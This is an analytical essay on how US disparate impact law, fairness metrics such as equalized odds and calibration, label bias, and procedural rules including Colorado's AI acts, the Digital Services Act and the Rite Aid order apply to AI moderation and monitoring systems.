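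The 1978 Uniform Guidelines are invalid under this reading, because under them an employer is expected to validate any procedure that has an adverse impact. According to the opinion, the documentation for a validation study includes between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study.

### Whose intent the figures would reveal

A court applying this reading to an AI overseer would have to find a person whose intent it might infer from the statistics. Suppose an AI moderator wrongly removes posts in one dialect three times as often as other posts. The people who labelled its training data may have disliked the dialect, but they didn't decide what the platform would remove. The managers who released the moderator made that decision, and they may have had no opinion of the dialect.

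Under the opinion, the platform would probably be excused. Intent can be inferred only after the legitimate reasons for a practice are ruled out, and an operator can nearly always give one, such as removing abuse.

Heriot and Kirsanow's own definition of discrimination might cover more cases, because they accept that discrimination need not be conscious. In their view, an employer who rejects a Hispanic applicant but would have hired an otherwise identical non-Hispanic one has discriminated, even if he is unaware of the double standard. An auditor can run that comparison on software more easily than on a manager. A filter that removes "I am a gay man" but passes "I am a straight man" applies the kind of double standard they describe, though a court would still have to decide whether a pattern in a model can count as a motive. The comparison is harder for dialects, because rewriting a post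 in another dialect changes many words at once.

### Refusing a cheap fix

An operator that knows of an improvement with no downside and refuses it could still be liable. According to the opinion, refusing such an alternative supports a strong inference that the employer wanted the unequal effect.

Suppose a platform tests three versions of a filter on posts by two groups of equal size. Each version catches 240 of the 300 violations, but the versions make different mistakes.

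| Version | False flags, group 1 | False flags, group 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A (in use) | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 20 |

If the platform knew about C and kept A, it would struggle to explain why. But the inference would disappear if C cost noticeably more to run, and probably also if C caught 238 violations instead of 240, even though so small a difference could easily be due to chance. Upstart would also be safe, because it said its monitor's fairer lending models would compromise accuracy, which was at least debatable. Paying people to review what a filter removes would not qualify as an alternative, because it adds a cost.

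A platform that had never tested C could not have refused it. The opinion therefore gives operators a reason not to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The rule that Scherer and his co-authors proposed has the same weakness.

The platform may face legal risk whether it adopts or rejects version B. B is as accurate as A and closes the gap, so rejecting it might suggest intent to discriminate. But B triples the false flags for group 1, and under the opinion, adopting it to even out the racial figures would be intentional discrimination against that group. The platform could choose C on accuracy alone, but a version like C won't always exist.

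### Whether shrinking a gap is disparate treatment

The answer depends largely on how and when the operator makes the change. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or to use different cut-offs for different races. An employer that disciplines staff based on software scores would therefore run a serious risk by setting a separate threshold for each racial group.

In *Ricci*, the majority applied the same ban to a change that looks neutral. New Haven had once used "banding", rounding exam scores to whole numbers and treating candidates with the same rounded score as equal. The majority said it would have been unlawful for the city to bring banding back after seeing the results in order to make minority candidates' scores appear higher.

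But the majority also said that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Timing mattered because the firefighters had relied on the announced rules, and many had studied for months at considerable expense. Retraining a moderator before its next release doesn't upset a comparable expectation, because people don't study for a content filter. The case for allowing changes to a reward model is even stronger, because it scores answers written by a machine, so nobody loses a promotion they had earned when a developer recruits a wider range of raters.

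Scalia joined the majority opinion in full, including the passage on design, even though his remark about discrimination "one step up the chain", like the Justice Department's rule about purpose, might seem to condemn all of this. His remark and that passage are compatible if the law distinguishes between correcting errors and aiming for a racial result. Relabelling tweets that annotators wrongly marked as abusive corrects an error, and would be worth doing even if nobody had counted flags by race. Training a model to produce equal flag rates whatever the posts contain looks more like aiming for a racial result.

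A platform outside Title VII might still face a claim under section 1981 if it set thresholds by race. The creators who sued YouTube lost their claim under that law because they could not show intent, and a written policy of separate thresholds would be much better evidence of it.

The constitutional objection is weaker for age and disability than for race. The Office of Legal Counsel leaves age discrimination out of its opinion because courts scrutinize classifications by age less strictly than those by race. Courts treat disability similarly, so the objection gives little reason to stop an exam company from adjusting its software for candidates whose disabilities make them look away from the screen.

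### Replies to the opinion

The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) rejected the premise about incentives the day after the opinion appeared. It argued that an employer who reacts to a disparity by choosing staff by race already breaks Title VII, and that disparate impact law only requires employers to show why a policy is necessary. New Haven's case shows that an employer may give in to the pressure anyway. But New Haven lost, and since then employers have known that a statistical gap alone does not justify acting on race. The opinion cites court cases and legal commentary for its claim about pressure, but gives no figures on how often employers respond as New Haven did.

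Other critics deny that the law contradicts itself. In her *Ricci* dissent, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Disparate Treatment and Equal Protection* (2009), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact "twin pillars" with the same objectives. The law professor Richard Primus, whose 2003 article Scalia cited, concluded that standards like Title VII's were "not now unconstitutional". The Supreme Court has since become more hostile to policies that take account of race, so his conclusion is now less secure.

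The 1991 Act is a bigger obstacle for the Justice Department. Congress required the employer to demonstrate business necessity, and told courts to follow the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The opinion nonetheless cites *Wards Cove* for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective after accounting for cost. That language does predate the cutoff, since it came from *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), but only four justices joined that part of *Watson*.

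The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepts that Congress acquiesced in *Griggs*, but an article from the Federalist Society denies that Congress ratified it in 1991.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and judges can interpret the statute themselves. They may find the opinion's reasoning persuasive after *Callais*, but the Supreme Court had not answered Scalia's question when the opinion came out.

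### State laws

Several states have put disparate impact into their own statutes or regulations. Under California's regulations on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim. This encourages employers to look for disparities, which the federal opinion discourages. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. New York wrote disparate impact into the employment provisions of its Human Rights Law in December 2025.

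New Jersey adopted broader rules the same month, covering housing, credit, contracts and places open to the public as well as jobs. So all four states' rules can apply to software employers use to monitor staff. New Jersey's could conceivably extend to a content moderator, if a court accepted that an online platform is a place open to the public. The platform would probably invoke Section 230, which defeated the LGBTQ creators' claim against YouTube.

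These laws may face a federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, or whether those rules have constitutional defects.

### Federal enforcement in December 2026

Federal agencies have withdrawn much of their own enforcement. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, reasoning that the regulations banned conduct that the statute allows. This change had more immediate force than the Title VII opinion, because the Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people could not sue under those regulations. Once the department stopped enforcing them, nobody could take its place. It may still use unequal outcomes to infer intent, according to the law firm analysis in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact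 Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*

The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If school software flags Black pupils more often than others, the department will no longer treat the disparity as discrimination unless it is intentional.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases, a change Appel (2026) reported on 11 August in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's view that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race. The FTC was one of the few federal agencies that might have questioned a consumer platform's filter.

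Ogletree Deakins (2026) counted ten planned actions at the EEOC, including an end to annual workforce reports. The agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Heriot and Kirsanow had used that guidance as their main example of the doctrine's harm.

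The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are likely to be rescinded next. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), removed references to them from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). In October the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, and the Justice Department submitted its own rescission.

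White House review does not itself repeal the guidelines, and employers must still keep the records the guidelines require. On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, federal officials extended approval for that record-keeping until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, and courts could still use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide.

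## The case for comparing errors instead of flag rates

The legal dispute is mostly about whether an operator should have to explain why it flags one group more often than another. Many computer scientists think flag rates are the wrong thing to compare. If one group posts more threats, a good filter will flag its posts more often. On this view, an overseer treats groups unequally when it makes more mistakes about one of them, by flagging more of its innocent posts or missing more of its violations.

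Comparing errors has a parallel in employment law. If innocent authors are a platform's equivalent of qualified applicants, the share of their posts that a filter flags is an error rate.

### Three ways to compare groups

Let F = 1 if the overseer flags an item and F = 0 if it doesn't. Let V = 1 if the item really breaks a rule and V = 0 if it doesn't. Then P(F = 1 | A) is the probability that the overseer flags an item from group A.

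Demographic parity requires equal flag rates:

P(F = 1 | A) = P(F = 1 | B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different standard called equalized odds. It requires the groups to have the same false-flag rate (the share of innocent items that the overseer flags) and the same miss rate (the share of violations that it lets pass):

P(F = 1 | V = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | V = 0, B)

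P(F = 0 | V = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | V = 1, B)

Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break a rule:

P(V = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(V = 1 | F = 1, B)

Hardt and his co-authors had two objections to demographic parity. It forbids even a perfect classifier if the groups break the rules at different rates. It also allows careless treatment of one group, as long as the flag rates match. A filter could flag real abuse in English and random posts in Somali at the same rate. This can happen by accident if a developer has little training data for one group.

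A gap in flag rates is evidence of error only if the groups break the rules equally often. Equal flag rates don't show that a filter is accurate either, since one that flags content at random has them too. Achara and Chhabra used a random classifier as the "Always Fair" baseline when they compared four commercial moderation classifiers. They measured demographic parity, the difference in flag rates between groups, and took a value near zero to mean "less group-dependent classification error".

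The coin toss also satisfies equalized odds, because it wrongly flags half of each group's innocent posts. So an auditor has to check how high the error rates are as well as whether they match. Still, equalized odds becomes easier to meet as a classifier improves, which isn't true of demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues add that equalized odds gives the developer a reason to collect better data on every group, because the group that the model classifies worst limits the model's overall performance.

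### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each post 10,000 items. In group A, 5% of the items break a rule, and in group B, 10% do. In each group, the filter catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the items that break no rule.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations the filter flags | 400 | 800 |
| Innocent posts the filter flags | 190 | 180 |
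| All flags | 590 | 980 |
| Flag rate | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 68% | 82% |

The filter satisfies equalized odds, but it looks unfair to group B under demographic parity because it flags B's posts about 1.7 times as often as group A's. Under equal precision, it looks unfair to group A, because 32% of the flags on A's posts are mistakes, compared with 18% for B.

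The flag rates differ because they depend on the base rate, p, as well as on the filter's errors:

flag rate = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-flag rate

Group B has 500 more violations than group A and 500 fewer innocent posts. The filter flags 80% of violations but only 2% of innocent posts, so it flags 390 more posts from group B. The gap would disappear only if the filter flagged violations and innocent posts at the same rate, which would make it useless for detecting violations.

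Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that links precision to the error rates:

false-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The formula comes from counting. Group A has 190 false flags and 400 correct ones, or 0.475 false flags for each correct flag. The correct flags make up 80% of the violations, and there is one violation for every 19 innocent posts. Multiplying 0.475 by 0.8 and dividing by 19 gives a false-flag rate of 0.02, or 2%.

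If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ between them on the right-hand side. The false-flag rates must therefore differ whenever the base rates do, unless the filter makes no false flags. If the operator adjusts the filter so that 80% of its flags are correct in both groups, while it still catches 80% of violations, it will wrongly flag 100 of A's innocent posts (1.1%) and 200 of B's (2.2%), so an innocent author in group B is about twice as likely to lose a post.

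### Why no scoring system can satisfy everyone

This conflict became well known because of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool's high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups.

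Both claims were correct. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect tool that was equally precise for both groups had to have different error rates for them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, which many overseers produce before applying a threshold. They considered three conditions:

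- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 break a rule, whichever group they come from.
- Innocent posts have the same average score in both groups.
- Violations have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so an operator can't avoid the problem by replacing its software with human reviewers.

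An auditor therefore has to choose, and the choice should depend on what a flag does. Chouldechova shows that if everyone rated high-risk gets a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for innocent members of one group equals the difference between the penalties times the gap in false-flag rates. Suppose a flag brings a 30-day suspension, and the false-flag rates for innocent users are 1% in one group and 3% in another. Innocent users in the second group lose 0.6 more days on average, or 6,000 days for every 10,000 of them. This is a good reason to compare false-flag rates when flags lead to punishment. Precision matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a flag, such as a teacher who receives an alert about a pupil.

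### How a legal rule became a software setting

Fairness software often reports something else, a ratio of selection rates under the name "disparate impact". Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace this usage to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and others. Under Feldman's definition, a dataset has disparate impact if:

P(favourable outcome | minority) / P(favourable outcome | majority) ≤ 0.8

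The formula resembles the four-fifths rule but leaves out most of the rule's context. The 1978 guidelines set out what enforcement agencies should treat as evidence in employment cases, whereas the formula defines disparate impact for any decision. The formula also uses the majority as the comparison group, instead of the group with the highest selection rate as in the guidelines, so it can't detect a practice that disadvantages the majority. It also omits business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

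The ratio doesn't decide a court case either, and the parties may first have to argue about whom to compare. For women who want to be firefighters in Brooklyn, the relevant population might be Brooklyn or all of New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose one that was too broad. A software toolkit treats whatever is in the dataset as the population, so this question doesn't come up.

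Watkins and colleagues surveyed the toolkits in February 2022. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, described a ratio above 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied the threshold to error rates as well, so a model could pass if one group's false-flag rate was between 80% and 125% of another's. The guidelines concern selection rates, so they don't support applying the threshold to error rates.

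Three open-source toolkits that suggested an 80% threshold had about 284,000 downloads combined. Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and avoided the legal term, had about 392,000. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and then borrowed the 80% figure from another toolkit.

The ratio also changes if an auditor counts unfavourable outcomes instead of favourable ones. In the worked example, group B's pass rate is 96% of group A's, which meets the four-fifths rule. But group A's flag rate is only 60% of group B's.

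Watkins and colleagues are right about the name, but their criticism doesn't make error rates the legal test either. Showing a gap in error rates would be only the first of the three steps.

### When equal error rates do harm

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reviews the mathematical definitions of fairness that had become popular over the previous decade. It argues against requiring either equal flag rates or equal error rates, because both requirements can hurt the people they are supposed to protect.

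Corbett-Davies and colleagues' main example is screening for diabetes. They used a health survey of about 15,000 US adults to estimate people's risk from age, body mass index and race. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people who don't have diabetes, they will test 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ too.

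Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But some Asian Americans with a relatively high risk would then go untested, and some white Americans would take a test that wasn't worth the trouble. Equalising the false positive rates would require a similar change and do similar harm.

The original gap arises even though everyone faces the same threshold, a problem economists call inframarginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. For example, a support forum for people who self-harm will contain many more innocent posts that are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones than a gardening forum will. A filter that applied one standard to both would wrongly flag more posts on the support forum.

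An operator could even equalise false-flag rates by making its predictions worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) demonstrated this with risk estimates for the Broward County defendants. They grouped low-risk Black defendants with high-risk ones and gave everyone in a group its average score, which moved many of them below the threshold for detention. Before the averaging, a randomly chosen Black defendant who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't 76% of the time. Once the false positive rates for Black and white defendants were equal, this had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An auditor who also compared miss rates would probably have noticed, because averaging the scores in this way leads courts to release more people who go on to reoffend.

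False-flag rates can also fall when the filter hasn't improved. If members of group B began posting thousands of harmless weather reports, their false-flag rate would drop, even though the filter would still remove the same innocent posts.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then choose a policy by weighing its harms and benefits. This is clearly right for diabetes screening, because the person who takes the test bears the harms and gets the benefits. But in moderation, an author who loses an innocent post may gain nothing from the filter, so a policy with the best total result can still put most of the harm on one group. Their mathematical argument is also weaker for moderation. They prove that when decisions involve competing goals, several stricter definitions of fairness almost always rule out policies that would do better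 on every goal, but the proof does not extend to equal flag rates or equal false positive rates.

A single threshold applies the same standard to every group only if a given score means the same thing for each. An auditor can check this by finding what share of each group's posts with scores of about 0.7 broke a rule. If the share is 70% in group A and 40% in group B, the filter is overstating the risk of B's posts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend this check but warn that a biased system can pass it. Suppose 60% of posts containing the word "queer" are abusive, and a filter gives them all a score of 0.6 regardless of context. The scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would remove every harmless post in which a gay user used the word.

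### Who decides what breaks a rule

Error rates, precision and calibration all compare an overseer's output with the truth. A lender can eventually see who repaid a loan, but when a filter marks a post as toxic, usually nothing happens later to prove it right or wrong. An auditor has to rely on a label from a person or another model instead. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, the comparison between groups is wrong too.

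The most serious objection to judging overseers by their errors is that the labels used to identify those errors may be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and describe it as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". In their example, Black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes, so a model trained to predict arrests will exaggerate the differences in offending. The model will still look accurate if an auditor tests it against more arrest records, because those records have the same bias.

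The same thing can happen with a moderator. Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 posts, and this time 500 posts in each group break a rule. The annotators label group A's posts correctly. In group B they also mark 400 harmless posts as violations because they misread the dialect, much as Sap and colleagues found with tweets. A developer trains a filter on these labels, and it flags 80% of the posts the annotators marked as violations and 2% of the rest. Group A's results are the same as in the first example, with a false-flag rate of 2%, a miss rate of 20% and precision of 68%. Group B's results depend on whether they are measured against the annotators' labels or against correct ones.

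| Group B | By the annotators' labels | By the actual rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 900 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 720 | 400 |
| False flags | 182 | 502 |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 5.3% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 44% |

The filter is more than two and a half times as likely to flag an innocent post from group B as one from group A. But an auditor who trusts the labels will find that it satisfies equalized odds, and its flags will even look more reliable for group B.

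The filter flags 9% of group B's posts and 5.9% of group A's. The annotators also recorded more violations in group B (900) than in group A (500), so the auditor may conclude that the flag rates differ because B breaks the rules more often.

If a corrected filter left all 400 harmless dialect posts alone and caught 400 real violations, it would appear to miss 500 of the 900 labelled violations, or 56%. Collecting more labels from the same annotators wouldn't help, since they would repeat the mistake.

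Label bias can hide misses as well. If annotators don't recognise a coded slur against group B, they will label the abuse as harmless. A filter trained on their labels will probably let it pass, and the audit will count this as a correct decision.

An auditor might use another AI model as the judge, but that model may have the same bias. According to Achara and Chhabra, OpenAI trained its moderation classifier using GPT-4, so an auditor who asked GPT-4 for the true labels would partly be comparing GPT-4 with itself. Achara and Chhabra's own audit has a related weakness, because one of its measures compared only comments that a separate classifier had rated as negative about the group mentioned. If that classifier tends to rate harmless comments about gay people as negative, it will distort the comparison.

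The problem is smaller for overseers whose decisions someone can check. Criminologists often prefer to predict arrests for violent crime because those records seem less biased than records of drug arrests. Similarly, an engineer can run code to see whether it is malware, or check a log to see whether an AI agent deleted files it was told to keep. There is no comparable test for "toxic" or "unsuitable for some audiences". Even where the danger is concrete, as with a request for a dangerous recipe, a guard model's refusal can prevent anyone from learning what the user would have done with the recipe.

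Flag rates have the advantage of needing no labels. In the example, they were the only figures in the audit that gave a reason to suspect the filter. An auditor who finds a gap in flag rates could ask people who know the dialect to relabel a sample of posts without seeing the filter's decisions, then calculate error rates from the new labels. This depends on finding annotators whom both the operator and the affected group trust.

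### What results alone cannot reveal

Even perfect labels would leave open whether a system is profiling people. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary scoring systems. The first looks like profiling because it adjusts people's scores using a trait that reveals their group but has no other connection to the outcome, such as the language they speak at home. The second doesn't look like profiling because it uses something that directly affects the outcome, such as income when predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

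Hardt and colleagues built the two cases so that the scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same statistics. Any test based only on those three things, including every measure in this section, will therefore give the same result for both systems. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know what information each system uses and why that information predicts the outcome.

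## The case for judging procedure instead of outcomes

Procedural rules can reveal some of what statistics don't show, because they make an operator explain its decisions. They typically require the operator to tell people that software is being used to judge them, give reasons for a decision against them and let them appeal. Some laws add a duty to look for and reduce risks in the system. Supporters think these rules protect people better than a numerical comparison of groups.

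Procedural safeguards such as appeals help people whom a group comparison would miss. Suppose exam software flags a candidate who looked away from the screen because a baby was crying in the next room. If the software makes that mistake equally often for every group, there is no disparity, but the candidate still deserves to have the result reinstated. An appeal can fix this without anyone collecting data on race or choosing between equal flag rates and equal error rates. Opponents of disparate impact tests fear that operators will adjust results by race, and an appeal gives them no reason to do so.

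### Moderation as a system

Some people who favour judging procedure doubt that appeals do much good. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that moderation is a changing system that nobody can govern by correcting individual errors. She wants regulators to focus on the choices a platform makes before anyone posts anything.

Lawyers tend to picture moderation as a court, in which moderators apply written rules to one post at a time and users appeal to a higher level. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek said this picture leaves out many of the decisions that matter most, such as how widely the software spreads a post. Platforms also remove accounts for acting together, whatever the accounts write. Someone reviewing a single post on appeal can't see these decisions.

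Her other argument is about scale. Partway through the interview, she guessed that Facebook had made about 300,000 removal decisions since the conversation started. No system will get all of those right, so a platform has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and, as a result, removed posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more counterfeit masks. A successful appeal by one volunteer doesn't change how strict the filter is.

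Douek would rather prevent errors by changing how platforms are organised. For example, she would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or try to gain users, because reporting on Facebook had shown other departments interfering with moderators' decisions. She also proposes annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits. She thinks US law could not go much further, because a statute that set a platform's error rate would violate the First Amendment. A law requiring equal error rates for every group would presumably face the same objection.

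Her case against appeals is weaker for overseers that make fewer, more serious decisions. A university, for example, can have someone watch the recording before it cancels an exam result.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law based on a duty to manage risk, then replaced it two years later with one based mainly on notice and appeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower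 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The table compares what the two acts require of a company that uses such a system, which both call a deployer.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Checks on the system | Yearly impact assessment and yearly review for discrimination | None |
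| Before a decision | Notice to the person, including the system's purpose | Notice, which may be a prominent public posting |
| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons | A description of the decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
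| If the system has discriminated | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |

Both acts cover important decisions in areas such as employment, education, housing and lending, but not filters on public platforms. The 2026 act explicitly excludes content moderation.

The earlier example of a call centre that dismisses staff for low clarity scores shows what Colorado gave up. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to check each year whether the software was discriminating, and it could hardly have done so without comparing staff born abroad with the others. Under the 2026 act, nobody has to find out whether staff born abroad lose their jobs twice as often. A dismissed worker will learn that the software played a part and can ask for a human review, but can correct only a wrong date in the file, not the clarity score.

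The review could still be valuable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the system's output. In this case, considering the evidence should mean listening to the calls. But an employer with thousands of low-paid staff may argue that listening to so many calls isn't commercially reasonable.

The legislature kept Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes in place alongside the new procedures. Workers can still sue under those statutes, compliance with the new act is no defence, and courts will divide fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. But the legislature removed the duty to look for discrimination before anyone sues.

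### Colorado's draft rules and the xAI lawsuit

Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August 2026 that covers, among other things, what counts as meaningful human review (summarised in Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

The revised draft would presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and then reached a result consistent with that output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. The objection is true of any single decision, but the company can rebut the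 presumption by showing that its reviewer looked at other substantial information, and the company holds the records.

The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

Enforcement may start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks it can fix. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job.

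Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged the 2024 act in federal court on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated the company's freedom of speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It alleged that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

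On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, under the 2024 act or any replacement, to ask for an injunction. The state can't penalise violations that occur before the court decides that request or in the 14 days afterwards (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) treats the pause as covering the new act too. If so, companies will have duties from 1 January but may face no penalties until well into 2027. The equal protection claim looks weaker against the new act, which contains neither the duty nor the exemption that the Justice Department attacked.

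California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026) notes that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's act also covers software that assists it. When California's rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

### The Digital Services Act

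The European Union applies procedural rules to content moderators. Under its Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or cuts off its income must generally give the author a specific reason and disclose whether software made the decision. Except on the smallest platforms, the author has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. An author who loses can take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

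With these rights, the YouTube creators whose suits failed in California could have demanded a reason for each restriction that the act covers, without proving anything about YouTube's motives or about other people's videos.

The act also includes the kind of system-wide duties Douek prefers. Platforms must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these figures down by official EU language. They must also assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

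Douek welcomed the turn towards risk assessment but criticised the individual rights. She questioned the six-month window, asking whether anyone gains much from settling the fate of a Facebook post after the world has moved on. Someone who commented on yesterday's news probably doesn't, but a video-maker whose channel the platform has shut down loses income every month and would still want the channel back after six.

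### The Rite Aid order

In the United States, the FTC reached a similar duty of care through consumer protection law. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC's complaint of December 2023 described thousands of false matches, including one that led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl.

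The FTC called this an unfair practice, which in US law means one that causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It mainly accused Rite Aid of carelessness, alleging that the company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had filled its database with poor-quality images, had barely trained staff to recognise mistakes and had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order bans the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If it later uses any automated biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to the database, investigate their complaints and shut the system down if it can't control the risks.

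A case like this doesn't depend on disparate impact, so the FTC could in principle bring another even though it has given up disparate impact claims. Colorado's new act would not have helped the girl, because shopping at a pharmacy isn't among the areas it covers. A right of appeal would not have helped much either, because Rite Aid didn't tell customers it was scanning their faces, and an appeal can't undo a search.

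### Who appeals

Even people who know about a decision seldom contest it. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on software. By the company's own figures, it removed about 11 million videos between April and June, and their creators appealed about 320,000 of those removals, or 3%. YouTube reinstated about half of the videos in those appeals, up from a quarter in the previous three months.

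This suggests that the software was making more mistakes, and that many people who made innocent videos probably never appealed. The share of wrong removals among all 11 million may still have been less than half, since people who knew they had broken a rule had less reason to appeal.

Appeals can create a disparity where the filter had none. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, A and B. Members of group B appeal less often, perhaps because the notices are in a language many of them read poorly.

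| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Innocent posts the filter removes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removals that authors appeal | 200 | 50 |
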